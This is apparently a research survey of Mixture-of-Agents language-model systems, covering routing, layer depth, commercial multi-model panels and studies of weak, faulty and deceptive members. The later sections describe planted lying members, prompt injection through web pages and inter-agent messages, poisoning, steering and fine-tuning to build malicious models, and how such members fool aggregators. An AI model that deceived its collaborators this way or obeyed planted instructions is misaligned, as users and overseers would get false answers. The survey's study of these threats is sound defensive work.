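The router learns from the members' confidence, so it needs no correct answers. For an answer of M tokens, the measure is predictive entropy,

PE = −(1/M) Σⱼ Σₓ pⱼ(x) log pⱼ(x)

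where pⱼ(x) is the probability that the model gave to token x at position j. A model that is nearly certain of every token has a PE close to 0. During training, all N members run at every step, and the router learns to give higher weights to those with lower entropy. Training used 40 to 80 questions per benchmark.

In the main test, every member was gpt-oss-120b with a different role and set of tools, such as a calculator, a code interpreter or a search engine. DMoA averaged 89.4% on nine benchmarks, compared with 77.7% for plain MoA and 74.2% for the model alone. With four different open models as members, DMoA averaged 75.6% on five of the benchmarks, compared with 67.3% for plain MoA. In an ablation on those five, a simpler router without memory of its earlier choices scored 2.6 points lower than the full router, so most of the lead over plain MoA doesn't depend on that memory.

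The efficiency comparison limited every system to the same number of members running at once, but it did not equalize the number of tokens. The paper reports that DMoA still used fewer tokens than the other systems. Going from four available members with at most two running to twenty with at most seven raised the MMLU score from 87.3% to 92.5%, but it also multiplied the number of tokens by 3.4.

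*MMoA* (Chu, 2026) adds a similar recurrent router to the original MoA. It scored 61.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 9.20 on MT-Bench, compared with 65.1% and 9.25 for the plain design. Chu presents these losses as a trade-off for calling fewer members and reports a time saving of up to 4.6%. That saving is not credible, because all eight figures in the running-time table are identical to the win rates that Wang and colleagues published for one, two, three and six drafts. The method is also unclear at a central point, because its formula multiplies each member's answer by a weight and adds up the results, which works for numbers but not for texts.

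### Whether more layers keep helping

*ReM-MoA* reports scores on five tests for several designs, all with the same depth and the same three small models. RMoA, a variant from 2025, selects a varied subset of the answers and passes on what changed between neighboring layers. The averages below are calculated from the reported scores.

| Full layers | Plain MoA | RMoA | Attention-MoA | ReM-MoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
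| 1 | 59.6 | 60.7 | 61.4 | 62.4 |
| 3 | 62.7 | 65.0 | 66.5 | 68.9 |
| 5 | 60.7 | 65.6 | 68.2 | 71.9 |
| 9 | 55.6 | 65.2 | 69.1 | 74.0 |

More layers can keep helping, but only with better links between them, and the returns shrink quickly. ReM-MoA gained 6.5 points from its second and third layers together. Its ninth layer took four more calls and added 0.2 points, with no gain on MMLU-redux or HellaSwag.

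ReM-MoA makes more model calls than the plain design at the same depth because it also calls the reviewer once per layer. At nine layers, it makes 37 calls and the plain design makes 28. In the published scores, ReM-MoA with three layers averaged 68.9% and the plain design with four layers averaged 61.9%, with 13 calls each. Their token counts may still differ, because the reviewer's explanations add text but each ReM-MoA member reads two references instead of three. Increasing the plain design from three to eight members per layer raised its three-layer average by only 0.2 points.

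Extra calls alone therefore don't explain ReM-MoA's lead over the plain design. The team didn't compare it with voting or with merging many samples from the best single model, which would both be harder to beat. Venkatraman and colleagues' repeated merging provides some support for depth. It beat voting on competition mathematics with about the same number of calls, though, as in ReM-MoA, each member read only part of the previous layer.

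The designs may rank differently in open-ended chat. RMoA beat the plain design on all five tests at every depth here, but in Wen and colleagues' experiments on AlpacaEval 2.0, RMoA scored 78.3% at best, compared with 88.6% for the plain design. Neither team had developed RMoA, so differences in how they set it up could partly explain the reversal.

### Judging steps and bad members

Several of these variants contain a step that could also screen out a bad member. SMoA's judge can remove the member's answer, ReM-MoA's reviewer can give the answer a low score, other members in Attention-MoA can point out its errors, and DMoA's router can leave the member out.

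Some evidence suggests that such steps catch ordinary mistakes, as in SMoA's probability question. In a chess problem from Wen and colleagues, the plain MoA proposed an illegal queen move. Attention-MoA's answer rejected that move because a bishop blocked the way, and gave the correct checkmate. SMoA also did better on safety. With DBRX as the base model, it scored 4.60 out of 5 for safety on Just-Eval, compared with 3.61 for the plain MoA and 2.11 for DBRX alone. The judge may have raised the score by removing unsafe answers, but the role descriptions could also have contributed.

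A deceptive member is harder to handle, and the same links could help it. In Attention-MoA, it would write suggestions for every other member as well as its own answer. In ReM-MoA, a persuasive wrong answer with a high score could stay among the best attempts and reach every later layer, whereas in the plain design it reaches only the next one. Even an answer that the reviewer recognizes as bad is still passed on as a warning.

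*Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* is the only paper on these variants that reports a test with planted bad members. The team replaced 20% to 80% of the members with ones instructed to lie. Systems with fixed links lost 6.5% to 12.7% of their accuracy, two other adaptive systems lost less than 5%, and DMoA lost only a little. These summary figures aren't broken down by the proportion of liars, so we can't tell from them how many DMoA tolerates.

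The reason for its resilience is also uncertain. The router learns to select confident members, and a model instructed to lie can be as confident as an honest one. The router may have avoided the lying members because their answers happened to have higher entropy, or the summarizer may have discarded those answers. If the router was responsible, a member that lies with low entropy could still be selected.

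## Mixture-of-Agents in products

Most 2026 products that combine models have far fewer layers than these research designs. Typically, several models answer in parallel, a judge compares the answers, and one model writes the reply. Wang and colleagues' cost figures support dropping the middle layers, since the first merge brought most of the gain. Unlike the 2024 system, some products let the members search the web, and others let the last model run commands as well as write text.

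### Panel, judge and writer

OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through a single interface, and in May 2026 it introduced a tool called Fusion. According to OpenRouter's *Fusion Router*, the guide for developers, a request first goes to an ordinary model, which decides whether the question needs a panel. If it does, three steps follow:

1. The panel members answer in parallel. Each can search the web and open pages.
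2. A judge compares the answers without merging them, and can also search the web. It lists the points that most members agree on, the contradictions, the points only some members covered, the insights of single members and the gaps that nobody filled.
3. The model that received the request uses this comparison to write the final answer.

The default panel consists of the latest Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini Pro models, but developers can choose a panel of one to eight models. OpenRouter's *Fusion*, a more technical reference page, describes a set-up in which the writer also receives the panel's original answers and acts as the judge unless the developer picks another model.

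The panel members are proposers and the writer is the aggregator, so only the judge's comparison is new. Wang and colleagues' prompt gave the aggregator no rule for disagreements, whereas Fusion's judge treats points that most members agree on as higher-confidence. In the Venus example, the judge would list the heat-trapping atmosphere as agreed and the surface temperature as one member's insight. It could list the false claim about the clouds as a contradiction or, because the other two members never mentioned clouds, as another insight.

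OpenRouter puts the cost of a default run at four to five times that of a single answer.

### OpenRouter's scores on DRACO

OpenRouter's evidence for Fusion comes from its own tests on DRACO, a benchmark by the search company Perplexity with 100 research tasks in ten fields. Each task has about 39 weighted criteria, some of which subtract points for errors. Thomas gives these scores from June 2026 in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the grader. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the final answer for every panel.

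| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 + GPT-5.5 | 69.0% |
| Opus 4.8 + GPT-5.5 + Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3% |
| Opus 4.8 + GPT-5.5 | 67.6% |
| Opus 4.8 + Opus 4.8 | 65.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 alone | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash + Kimi K2.6 + DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro alone | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.0% |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 alone | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 45.4% |
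| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 43.1% |

Most of the gain didn't require diverse models, although Thomas presents the results as evidence of their value. Opus fused with itself, a small Self-MoA, scored 6.7 points more than Opus alone. Replacing the second Opus with GPT-5.5 raised the score another 2.1 points, and adding Gemini raised it 0.7 more. Thomas gives no margins of error, so the 0.7-point difference may be noise.

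He attributes a good part of the 6.7 points to the synthesis step. But two copies of Opus can also do more searches than one, and he suggests elsewhere in the post that Opus would score higher with a larger search budget. A single Opus with twice the search budget would have been a fairer comparison.

The scores for single models also depend heavily on the set-up. An earlier version of Thomas's (2026) post, *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion*, reported 40.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 27.3% for Kimi K2.6. Both scored at least 19 points higher in June, but the panel of cheap models that included them rose only from 63.8% to 64.7%, even though Opus had replaced Gemini 3 Flash as its writer. The panel's lead over its best member therefore shrank from 21.8 points to 4.4. Thomas doesn't explain the change.

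In the May results, adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to a panel of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did not improve the overall score, which went from 66.0% to 65.9%. The larger panel scored 2.4 points higher on academic questions and 2.7 points lower on general knowledge. Thomas acknowledges that one model can hold back the others.

In the June table, the scores for Fable and its panel cover only 93 of the 100 tasks because Fable's content filters blocked the other seven. DRACO's scores can also shift by 10 to 25 points depending on the grader, although the ranking of systems stays fairly stable.

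### When the last model can act

Hermes Agent, a program from the AI company Nous Research, runs a model in a loop in which it calls a tool, such as a command line, reads the result and decides what to do next. Nous Research's *Mixture of Agents* describes a mode in which other models privately advise the aggregator before it starts, and the aggregator's output can then trigger real tool calls. If the aggregator accepts a wrong suggestion, the result can therefore be a changed file as well as a wrong sentence.

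The advisers have no tools. They receive the text of the conversation but not the agent's system prompt or its record of tool calls. By default, they advise once for each user message, and the aggregator does the remaining work alone. Before July 2026, they advised again at every step, which kept the advice current but multiplied the cost.

On Nous Research's own HermesBench, Opus 4.8 with advice from GPT-5.5 scored 0.820, compared with 0.761 for Opus alone and 0.741 for GPT-5.5 alone. The company takes this as confirmation that a second perspective helps. But it reports no run in which Opus advised itself, and OpenRouter's results suggest that self-advice might have produced much of the same gain.

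vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, added its own Fusion to its routing software and describes it in vLLM's *Beyond One Model*. The operator writes rules that decide which requests go to a panel, so easy questions can still go to a single cheap model. All the members can run on the operator's own machines. As in Hermes, only the last model can call tools, but vLLM's panel members can read the results of earlier tool calls. The team cites OpenRouter's scores as outside evidence and says that the quality of its own version still needs a larger public evaluation.

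### LiteLLM's 21 tasks

LiteLLM makes software that connects applications to many model providers. Its *Model Fusion* reports a test on 21 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where an agent must complete jobs on a command line, such as recovering a password or writing a file compressor. Claude Fable 5 worked alone in one run. In the other, Fable, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each proposed the next piece of work, and Fable merged the proposals.

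| | Fable alone | Fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 9 of 21 | 14 of 21 |
| Total cost | $67.13 | $91.64 |
| Cost per solved task | $7.46 | $6.55 |
| Agent turns | 395 | 169 |
| Median time per turn | 6 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Median time per task | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |

Fusion cost 36% more in total but 12% less per solved task. Each turn took five times as long, but Fusion needed fewer than half as many turns, so a typical task took only three minutes longer.

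Twenty-one tasks are too few to establish the gain. The two systems had the same result on 14 of them, eight solved by both and six by neither. Of the other seven, fusion solved six and Fable alone solved one. If the two systems were equally good, each of these seven tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split of six to one or wider, in either direction, would happen with probability

2 × (7 + 1) / 2⁷ = 12.5%

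That is likely enough that the result could be luck, and LiteLLM itself calls the result directional. The company ran each system only once, so a repeat could change several of the outcomes. Time limits also affected the outcomes, since Fable on its own ran out of time on two of the six tasks that fusion gained, and fusion ran out of time on the one it lost.

LiteLLM attributes the gain to different models approaching a task differently. That may be right, but there was no run in which Fable merged three of its own proposals.

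### Model councils

Microsoft has two multi-model modes in Researcher, the part of its Copilot assistant that writes reports from the web and a company's files. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026), by a Microsoft employee who posts as gauravanand, describes both. Critique is a 1-1 chain with no panel, in which one model writes a draft and a second checks the draft's sources, looks for gaps and produces an improved report.

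Model Council is closer to an MoA. A GPT model and a Claude model each write a full report, and a judge summarizes where they agree, where they differ and what each adds. According to Microsoft's support page, it keeps both reports in full so the user can choose between them or combine them. The mode is available only in Frontier, an early-access program.

Microsoft published scores for Critique but not for Council. On DRACO, Critique scored 7.0 points above the best system in the benchmark's original paper. Its largest gain over Researcher with a single model was in breadth and depth (3.33 points), and its gain in factual accuracy was smaller (2.58 points). The grader was GPT-5.2, so these scores are not comparable with OpenRouter's.

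Perplexity launched its own Model Council in February 2026. Thomson Reuters, in a blog series on AI advisers, describes it as three models (Claude, GPT and Gemini) and a fourth "chair" model that combines their answers. The technology news site CIOL reports that the chair resolves conflicts where it can and marks where the models agree and differ. Unlike Microsoft's version, Perplexity's produces a merged answer.

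### Who and what the user has to trust

A default Fusion panel uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and OpenRouter handles everything that connects them. The default settings select the latest model in each family rather than a fixed version, so a panel that a developer tested in June may have different members in October.

Each of these companies may also receive the user's question. In Microsoft's Researcher, the customer's administrator must allow Anthropic's models before anyone can use Claude. With vLLM, an operator can avoid outside companies. Hermes has a filter for advice that repeats private data such as email addresses or access keys, but it is off by default. One of the filter's two settings still passes the unfiltered text to the aggregator.

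Users often can't check what each member contributed, although Microsoft's Council displays the separate reports and vLLM can include every member's answer in its trace. Fusion returns the separate answers to the model that writes the reply, but someone using an application built on it sees them only if the developer displays them. OpenRouter's product page directs customers to their activity log to find out which models ran. The panel may also be smaller than users expect. If two of three members fail, Fusion still reports success, with a note of the failures, and there is no second answer to compare with the remaining one.

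Models often make the same mistakes, so agreement between members is weaker evidence than it appears, even when they come from different companies. Model judges also have this problem: Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that ten were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent judges. Ding (2026) found in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that models from different companies share even confident errors.

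Web search adds another source of shared errors. If all three members read the same false page, they may repeat its claim, and the judge will count a single source as agreement among three models. While searching during OpenRouter's tests, panel members also came across DRACO's grading criteria, and the company had to block the sites that hosted them. Thomas calls the discovery coincidental and says he produced all the June scores after the block.

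Someone can therefore influence a panel without controlling any of its models. A web page can contain text written to look like instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a survey of such pages, notes that applications have no reliable way to keep instructions separate from data.

A larger panel is also more likely to open such a page. In a default Fusion run, three members and the judge can all read the web. If each had an independent 5% chance of opening a planted page, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, compared with 5% for a single model.

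Once one member has read the page, its answer passes the content to the other members. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that 31% of attempts to pass planted instructions from one agent to another succeeded. The instructions travelled in internal messages, which filters on user input never inspect. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), the models that best resisted planted evidence tended to be the most easily swayed by other models (a rank correlation of −0.76).

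Hermes and vLLM give tools only to the last model, so a misled member can't delete a file or send a message itself. But it can still recommend such an action to the last model, which can carry it out.

### Independent tests

As of October 2026, no independent evaluation of any of these panels appears to have been published. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) tested routers from OpenRouter and vLLM, but those pick one model for each question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) is more relevant because it compares routing, voting and fusion, using 15 current models and a wider pool of 67 for one measurement. However, it tests its own systems, not the commercial ones.

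There also appears to be no published test of how these products respond to a deceptive member or a planted web page. The vendors' own scores all come from panels with no deceptive members.

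## Weak, faulty and deceptive members

Even a panel with no deceptive members will produce some wrong answers. A member can be wrong because it lacks the skill, something failed, it read something false, or someone instructed or trained it to mislead. All four causes can produce the same text, but each needs a different remedy.

### Four kinds of bad member

| Kind | What the member does | Why | What would correct it |
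|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Often gives wrong or vague answers to hard questions | It lacks the knowledge or skill | A better model |
| Faulty | Gets a question wrong that it can normally answer | A slip, an invented fact, a bad setting or a software bug | Another attempt or a repair |
| Misinformed | Reasons properly from something false | Its prompt, a web page or a database contains false material | True material |
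| Deceptive | Argues for a wrong answer or hides the right one | Its instructions or training favor wrong answers | New instructions or retraining |

A deceptive member doesn't need intentions like a person's. It is enough that someone's instructions or training push it towards wrong answers.

The cloud explanation in the Venus example could come from any of the four. A small model may never have learned that the clouds of Venus reflect most sunlight. A better model may get this wrong one time in twenty. A third may have found the false claim on a web page, and a fourth may have been instructed to blame the clouds.

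The categories are less distinct in practice than in the table. Suppose a member searches the web for how long a medicine keeps after opening and finds a false figure that someone planted on a page. If the member repeats the figure and cites the page, it is misinformed, because the person who planted the figure meant to mislead but the member wasn't instructed to. If the page also contains an instruction to dismiss every other source, and the member obeys it, the member is deceptive for that question, even though its weights and its developer's instructions haven't changed.

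If the member had also read three reliable pages with the right figure, it would be faulty as well as misinformed. This combination seems to be common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs of several multi-agent systems. In 90% of the failed runs from one system, Magentic-One, evidence against the error was present but no member used it.

False material doesn't always produce a wrong answer. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) studied trading systems in which three analysts advise on a decision. Attacks that compromised one analyst's channel to make the system buy succeeded 51.2% of the time through social media and 44.2% through news, but only 9.5% through market data. According to the paper, a compromised analyst must also reliably recommend the action the attacker wants.

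An attacker can also build falsehoods into a model's weights. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes an attack that makes a member more persuasive and changes its stored knowledge of a particular subject. The false fact alone would make the member misinformed, but the persuasion training brings it closer to being deceptive.

Researchers define these categories differently. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) calls every unreliable member "Byzantine", a computer science term for a component that may behave in any way. It divides these members into adversarial ones, which break the system's rules, and faulty ones, including weak models, which follow the rules but produce wrong or noisy answers. It treats faulty members as only temporarily unreliable, since reading better answers may correct them. Wolf and colleagues use "deceptive"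 more broadly than the table does. One of their two deceptive types, the promoter, has the same instructions as an honest member but receives a wrong answer labelled as correct, so strictly speaking it is misinformed.

### Why the aggregator may not tell them apart

If a weak member and a deceptive member would write the same false sentence, the aggregator receives the same prompt from either one, and the probabilities of its possible outputs are also the same. It could reject the claim using what it learned in training, but it could not determine whether the member was weak or deceptive.

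Whether a false claim comes from a weak member or a deceptive one may not matter much for a single question, since the aggregator only has to decide whether the claim is true. It matters more over many questions, because a weak member's mistakes will be scattered and some will be obvious, whereas a deceptive member can repeat one falsehood every time the subject comes up. A developer might notice this pattern in a month of logs, but the aggregator in a basic MoA has no such record.

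In practice, weak and deceptive members often write different text, and the differences can favor the deceptive member. A weak answer may be vague, while a deceptive one can be fluent, detailed and full of invented evidence. In an example from *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the other members noticed an error in a program when the code had no comments, but accepted the same code when a comment claimed that the bug was fixed.

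Asking members how confident they are doesn't solve the problem, because a deceptive member can claim to be certain. Lee and colleagues tested an earlier method that relies on members' reported confidence. Their network had four strong members, two weaker ones and an adversary that always reported full confidence. With every member connected to every other, the strong members' accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 81% to 50% after the members exchanged answers, while the weaker members' accuracy rose from 23% to 49%. Some of the strong members' decline may have come from the weaker members' answers rather than the adversary's.

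Unintentional errors can also take several steps to produce visible effects. In the failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced, the median delay before a visible symptom was 5 steps for an invented fact and 8.5 steps for a misread observation. These medians come from only 25 and 10 cases, respectively.

### Why researchers study bad members

Bad members can enter a system mainly because different parties can supply its models. *Among Us* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026; not the Yang of AgentAuditor) describes a future in which many organizations train models separately and combine them. Someone could contribute a model that helps users get around safety rules, one that reasons badly on purpose, or one that favors a political cause. Huang and colleagues make a similar point about companies that each sell a specialist agent. Without central control over quality, a buyer may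 assemble a team that includes a bad agent, whether or not its maker intended harm.

A model from a trustworthy supplier can still be a risk, because an attacker can compromise it later through its instructions, its training data or the material it reads. This risk is more relevant to current commercial panels than sabotage by a supplier, because their large suppliers are unlikely to plant a deliberately harmful model, while the models often read the open web.

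Wolf and colleagues add that nobody had tested MoA's assumption that its member models act in good faith, although earlier research had found serious misbehavior in single models. Testing it was becoming more urgent because developers were starting to use groups of models in medicine, law and education. In early 2025, four of the top ten entries on AlpacaEval's community leaderboard used MoA designs.

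Wolf, Huang, Yang and their colleagues all created the bad members they studied, so their results show how much damage such a member can do, but not how often one occurs.

### One bad member in three structures

In a study that first appeared in August 2024, Huang and colleagues asked whether the way members are connected affects how much damage a faulty member does. They sorted six existing multi-agent systems into three structures. In a linear system, members work one after another, as when an analyst passes a plan to a coder, who passes a program to a tester. In a flat system, members exchange messages as equals. In a hierarchical system, a higher-level member directs or judges the others, as when a judge evaluates two debaters.

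The tasks were programming, arithmetic with hidden traps, translation and predicting which of two answers people preferred. Each had a score from 0 to 100. The team made one member bad at a time, in two ways:

- AutoTransform rewrites the member's role description so that it still does its job but adds errors that are hard to spot.
- AutoInject leaves the member alone and changes its messages before the others read them. By default, it puts errors into a fifth of the lines or sentences.

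Huang and colleagues call both kinds of member faulty. According to the table above, the first kind is deceptive because it follows instructions to hide errors, and only the second resembles a faulty member.

The 2025 conference version gives average drops of 23.7 points for linear systems, 10.5 for flat ones and 5.5 for hierarchical ones. They can be checked against the scores in its appendix:

| Loss in points | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical |
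|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, AutoTransform | 17.4 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-3.5, AutoInject | 17.4 | 14.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o, AutoTransform | 37.1 | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o, AutoInject | 23.0 | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| Average | 23.7 | 10.5 | 5.5 |

The paper's conclusion instead gives losses of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical systems. These are the two GPT-3.5 losses, 6.4 and 4.9 points, as percentages of the original score of 53.0, so they don't contradict the 5.5 points.

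Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o more than doubled the damage that AutoTransform did to linear systems. Huang and colleagues explain that GPT-3.5 tended to lose track of its instruction to make errors, and made corrections when other members asked for them. GPT-4o, the more capable model, followed the instruction more reliably.

They attribute the strength of hierarchical systems to the higher-level member, which sees several versions of the same answer, whereas the tester in a chain sees only one program. An MoA doesn't exactly match any of the three structures. It passes text only forward, as a chain does, but its aggregator also reads several answers to the same question. By this explanation, an MoA should cope fairly well with a bad proposer.

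The ranking is less secure than the averages suggest, because each structure is represented by only two systems, which also differ in their prompts, their number of members and the job of the bad member. A closer comparison used four members on the arithmetic task, arranged either around a leader or with everyone connected to everyone. The team with a leader fell from 36% to 30% and 28% under the two methods, a loss of three and four correct answers out of 50. The fully connected team fell from 28% to 20% and 16%, a loss of four and six. With Llama-3.1-70B in place of the GPT models, hierarchical systems again lost the least, but under AutoInject the flat systems lost more than the linear ones (40.2 points versus 35.1).

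The bad member's role also matters. In the main tests, the bad member was always a worker, never the judge. Programming scores were lower when Huang and colleagues moved the fault to a member that gives instructions. One flat system scored 25.3 with a bad instructor and 29.3 with a bad assistant, and a linear one scored 22.0 with a bad product manager and 26.8 with a bad engineer.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports a much stronger effect in systems built around a central member. In LangGraph, a framework for building such systems, an error that entered at the center spread to the whole system every time. The paper models the early spread with a table of the links between members. The table's main eigenvector has one entry for each member, and the larger a member's entry, the faster an error that starts there grows. In a star with one hub and three workers, the hub's entry is √3 (about 1.7)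 times a worker's.

This formula doesn't carry over directly to an MoA, because an error can grow this way only if messages circulate, which they don't in an MoA. But the aggregator is still the most vulnerable position. If it is the bad member, the system still returns its text as the reply, however good the proposers were.

A different kind of fault can reverse the ranking. In one task from *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a message late in the process never arrived, and flat systems still succeeded 94.4% to 100% of the time, while sequential and hierarchical ones failed every time. An agent in a flat system may be able to get the missing information from another agent, which is often impossible in a strict sequence or hierarchy. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model, in which the spread of an error depends on where it enters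 and which output the system returns, as well as on the links between agents.

Having more members does seem to help against accidental failures. *ResMAS* (2026) made members fail at random and found that groups were more robust than a single agent, and that larger groups with more links were more robust still. Huang and colleagues' results mostly agree. A single GPT-3.5 agent fell from 48.0 to 21.7 under AutoTransform and to 31.7 under AutoInject, while every group of GPT-3.5 agents still scored at least 38.

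### Subtle errors and obvious ones

Programming scores fell most in Huang and colleagues' tests, by an average of 22.6 points, compared with 9.9 for arithmetic, 5.4 for judging answers and 4.7 for translation. One wrong line can break a whole program but may hardly change a translation's score.

Subtle errors also did more harm than obvious ones. Without errors, the six systems averaged 64.7 on programming with GPT-3.5. Syntax errors, which other members can often spot, reduced the average to 47.8, while code that looked correct but did the wrong thing reduced it to 39.2.

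The team also varied how often the bad member made errors. When a fifth of its messages contained errors in a fifth of their lines, the average was 60.6. Raising the share of messages with errors to three-fifths lowered the average to 47.5, while raising the share of faulty lines in each of those messages instead lowered it only to 53.8. A message full of mistakes can prompt the other members to ask for a new version, so a badly broken member is easier to handle than one that is slightly wrong every time.

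Adding errors even improved some systems. The debate system with a judge gained up to 12.1% on the answer-judging task. In one programming example, another member noticed the planted error and asked for a correction, and the new version also fixed an older mistake that nobody had mentioned. These gains appeared almost entirely with AutoInject. AutoTransform instructs a member to hide its errors, so they rarely give other members such a useful warning.

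### One malicious model among six

Yang and colleagues compared a wider range of ways to combine models. They started with five versions of Qwen2.5-7B, each fine-tuned on different material, and added one malicious model. They made this model in four ways:

- **Prompting** gives an ordinary model instructions to behave badly.
- **Activation steering** changes the numbers inside the model as it runs, pushing them in a direction linked to false statements.
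- **Fine-tuning** trains the model on wrong or unsafe answers.
- **Reinforcement learning** with a reversed reward makes the answers that a grader dislikes more likely.

The study tested eight ways of combining the models: two routers, a debate, a feedback method in which models comment on each other's answers, two methods that combine the models' token scores, and two that merge their weights. It used ten datasets covering safety, reasoning, knowledge, programming and following instructions.

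Routing had by far the largest losses. The table gives the worst average loss for the routers and the two methods that exchange text. The first three numeric columns are calculated from the published scores and the number of questions in each dataset.

| Method | Five good models | With a malicious sixth | Loss in points | Loss as a share of the original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 59.0 | 56.2 | 2.8 | 4.8% |
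| Feedback | 48.4 | 45.0 | 3.4 | 7.1% |
| LLM Router | 61.3 | 48.0 | 13.3 | 21.7% |
| Graph Router | 56.4 | 36.7 | 19.7 | 35.0% |

Routing is so vulnerable because no other model checks the chosen model's answer. Suppose the router scores B with good models, the malicious model scores m by itself, and the router sends it a share s of the questions. If those questions are typical, the new score is

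(1 − s) × B + s × m

On GSM8K, the steered model scored zero alone. LLM Router fell from 57.6% to 42.0%, which means it sent about 27% of the questions to that model. Graph Router fell from 73.8% to 26.0%, which implies it sent about 65% of them there. The debate went from 65.3% to 65.9% with the same steered model as a member, because the other five models still had their own answers and could ignore the sixth model's.

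In one published case, a question describes two people who bake 30 and 60 cookies and eat 10 while the cookies cool. The original router picked a good model, which answered 80. With the malicious model in the pool, the router picked it instead, and it answered 70 because it subtracted the 10 cookies twice.

Poor routers probably also add to the routing losses. A router with an accurate record of its members' performance would never choose a model that gets everything wrong.

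The steered model is a doubtful example of deception because it was closer to broken, scoring below 3% on eight of the ten datasets when used alone. It caused the largest losses in both routers, but the fine-tuned models caused the largest losses in debate and feedback. The fine-tuned models were still fairly competent at some tasks, scoring 60.4% on MMLU-redux compared with 61.3% for the ordinary model, so their wrong answers may have been more believable. That fits Huang and colleagues' finding about subtle errors, and it suggests that the type of bad member that does the most harm in a router differs from the type that does the most harm in debate and feedback.

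The smaller differences are weak evidence. Yang and colleagues compared five good models with the same five plus a malicious one, not with six good ones. Some scores rose when the malicious model was added. The feedback method's score, for example, rose from 48.4 to 53.9 with the model trained on reversed rewards. In GSM8K tests with a team of five different open models, the malicious member lowered the score in five of eight cases.

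Methods that combine models more deeply looked safer. Averaging token scores caused no overall loss, and neither did a merging method that keeps a model only if it improves the result. However, Yang and colleagues tested these methods only with models whose weights had been changed by training, not with the prompted or the steered model. They also tested defenses for the routers and the text-based methods, and an outside supervisor recovered most of the lost performance.

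None of the eight methods was a layered MoA. Debate is the closest, but it has no single aggregator that everything depends on. The small loss in debate is a reason to hope that a useless proposer would do little harm to an MoA, but it doesn't show what a persuasive bad proposer could do, or what would happen if the bad model were the aggregator.

### Bad behavior without a bad member

A system can also become less safe when no member is weak, faulty, misinformed or deceptive. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer, 2026) studied members that exchange internal states (the numbers a model computes as it works) instead of text, which saves tokens and time. A small trained link converts one model's numbers into a form the next can use.

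The team trained the links on harmless tasks and left the models unchanged. One layout resembles a small MoA, with two expert models and a third that summarizes their contributions. The links cut its average time per question from 8.4 seconds to 3.3, but its score for complying with harmful requests rose from 12.5 to 20.8 on a scale of 100. In two other layouts, the score rose from below 5 to above 31. The models became less likely to begin with a refusal, possibly because the training rewarded only completing tasks.

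Deliberate tampering with the links raised the scores much further, and retraining only the links repaired most of the damage. A developer who tested each model separately would have missed the problem, and couldn't have found it by reading messages because the members no longer exchange text.

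## What one deceptive member can do

In Yang and colleagues' debates, a malicious sixth model lowered scores by at most 2.8 points on average. Wolf and colleagues measured much larger losses in March 2025, in what is still the main study of deception inside an MoA. They put deceptive members into 3-3-1 systems and tested the systems on QuALITY, a reading test, and on AlpacaEval 2.0.

### A reading test with a hidden passage

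QuALITY consists of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens. Each question has four options, one of them correct. Wolf and colleagues used 500 questions chosen at random from those labeled hard in the dataset.

The six members of the first two layers can read the passage, but the aggregator can't. A truthful member also receives the right answer, and must write an explanation that guides a reader towards it without stating it. The aggregator reads the three explanations from the second layer and picks an option. The test measures whether the aggregator can tell good guidance from bad without seeing the passage. It is a poor measure of how well a group understands a story, because the truthful members are given the answer.

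Without any references, Llama-3.1-70B picked the right option 46.2% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The wording of the options probably gives some answers away. The model may also have seen some of the questions before, since they come from the dataset's public training portion.

The set-up is based on a simpler experiment in *Large Language Models as Misleading Assistants in Conversation* (Hou, Shi and colleagues, 2024), in which a model answered QuALITY questions after a conversation with GPT-4, which could read much more of the passage. When GPT-4 received a wrong answer labelled as right and tried to be helpful, the other model's accuracy was 15.2 to 23 points lower than with a truthful assistant. When GPT-4 was told to lie subtly, accuracy was only 3.6 to 7 points lower, possibly because safety training makes models reluctant to lie on purpose.

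Wolf and colleagues used two types of deceptive member:

- A **promoter** has the same instructions as a truthful member, but the label "correct" is on a randomly chosen wrong option. It argues for that option without any instruction to mislead.
- An **opposer** argues for a wrong option and also against the right one, which its prompt labels as incorrect. It doesn't have to stick to the passage.

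Besides accuracy, they report a deception success rate,

DSR = N_d / N

where N is the number of questions and N_d is the number on which the aggregator chose the option that the deceptive member argued for. If the aggregator is right on 300 of 500 questions, picks the promoted option on 150 and another wrong option on 50, accuracy is 60% and the DSR is 30%.

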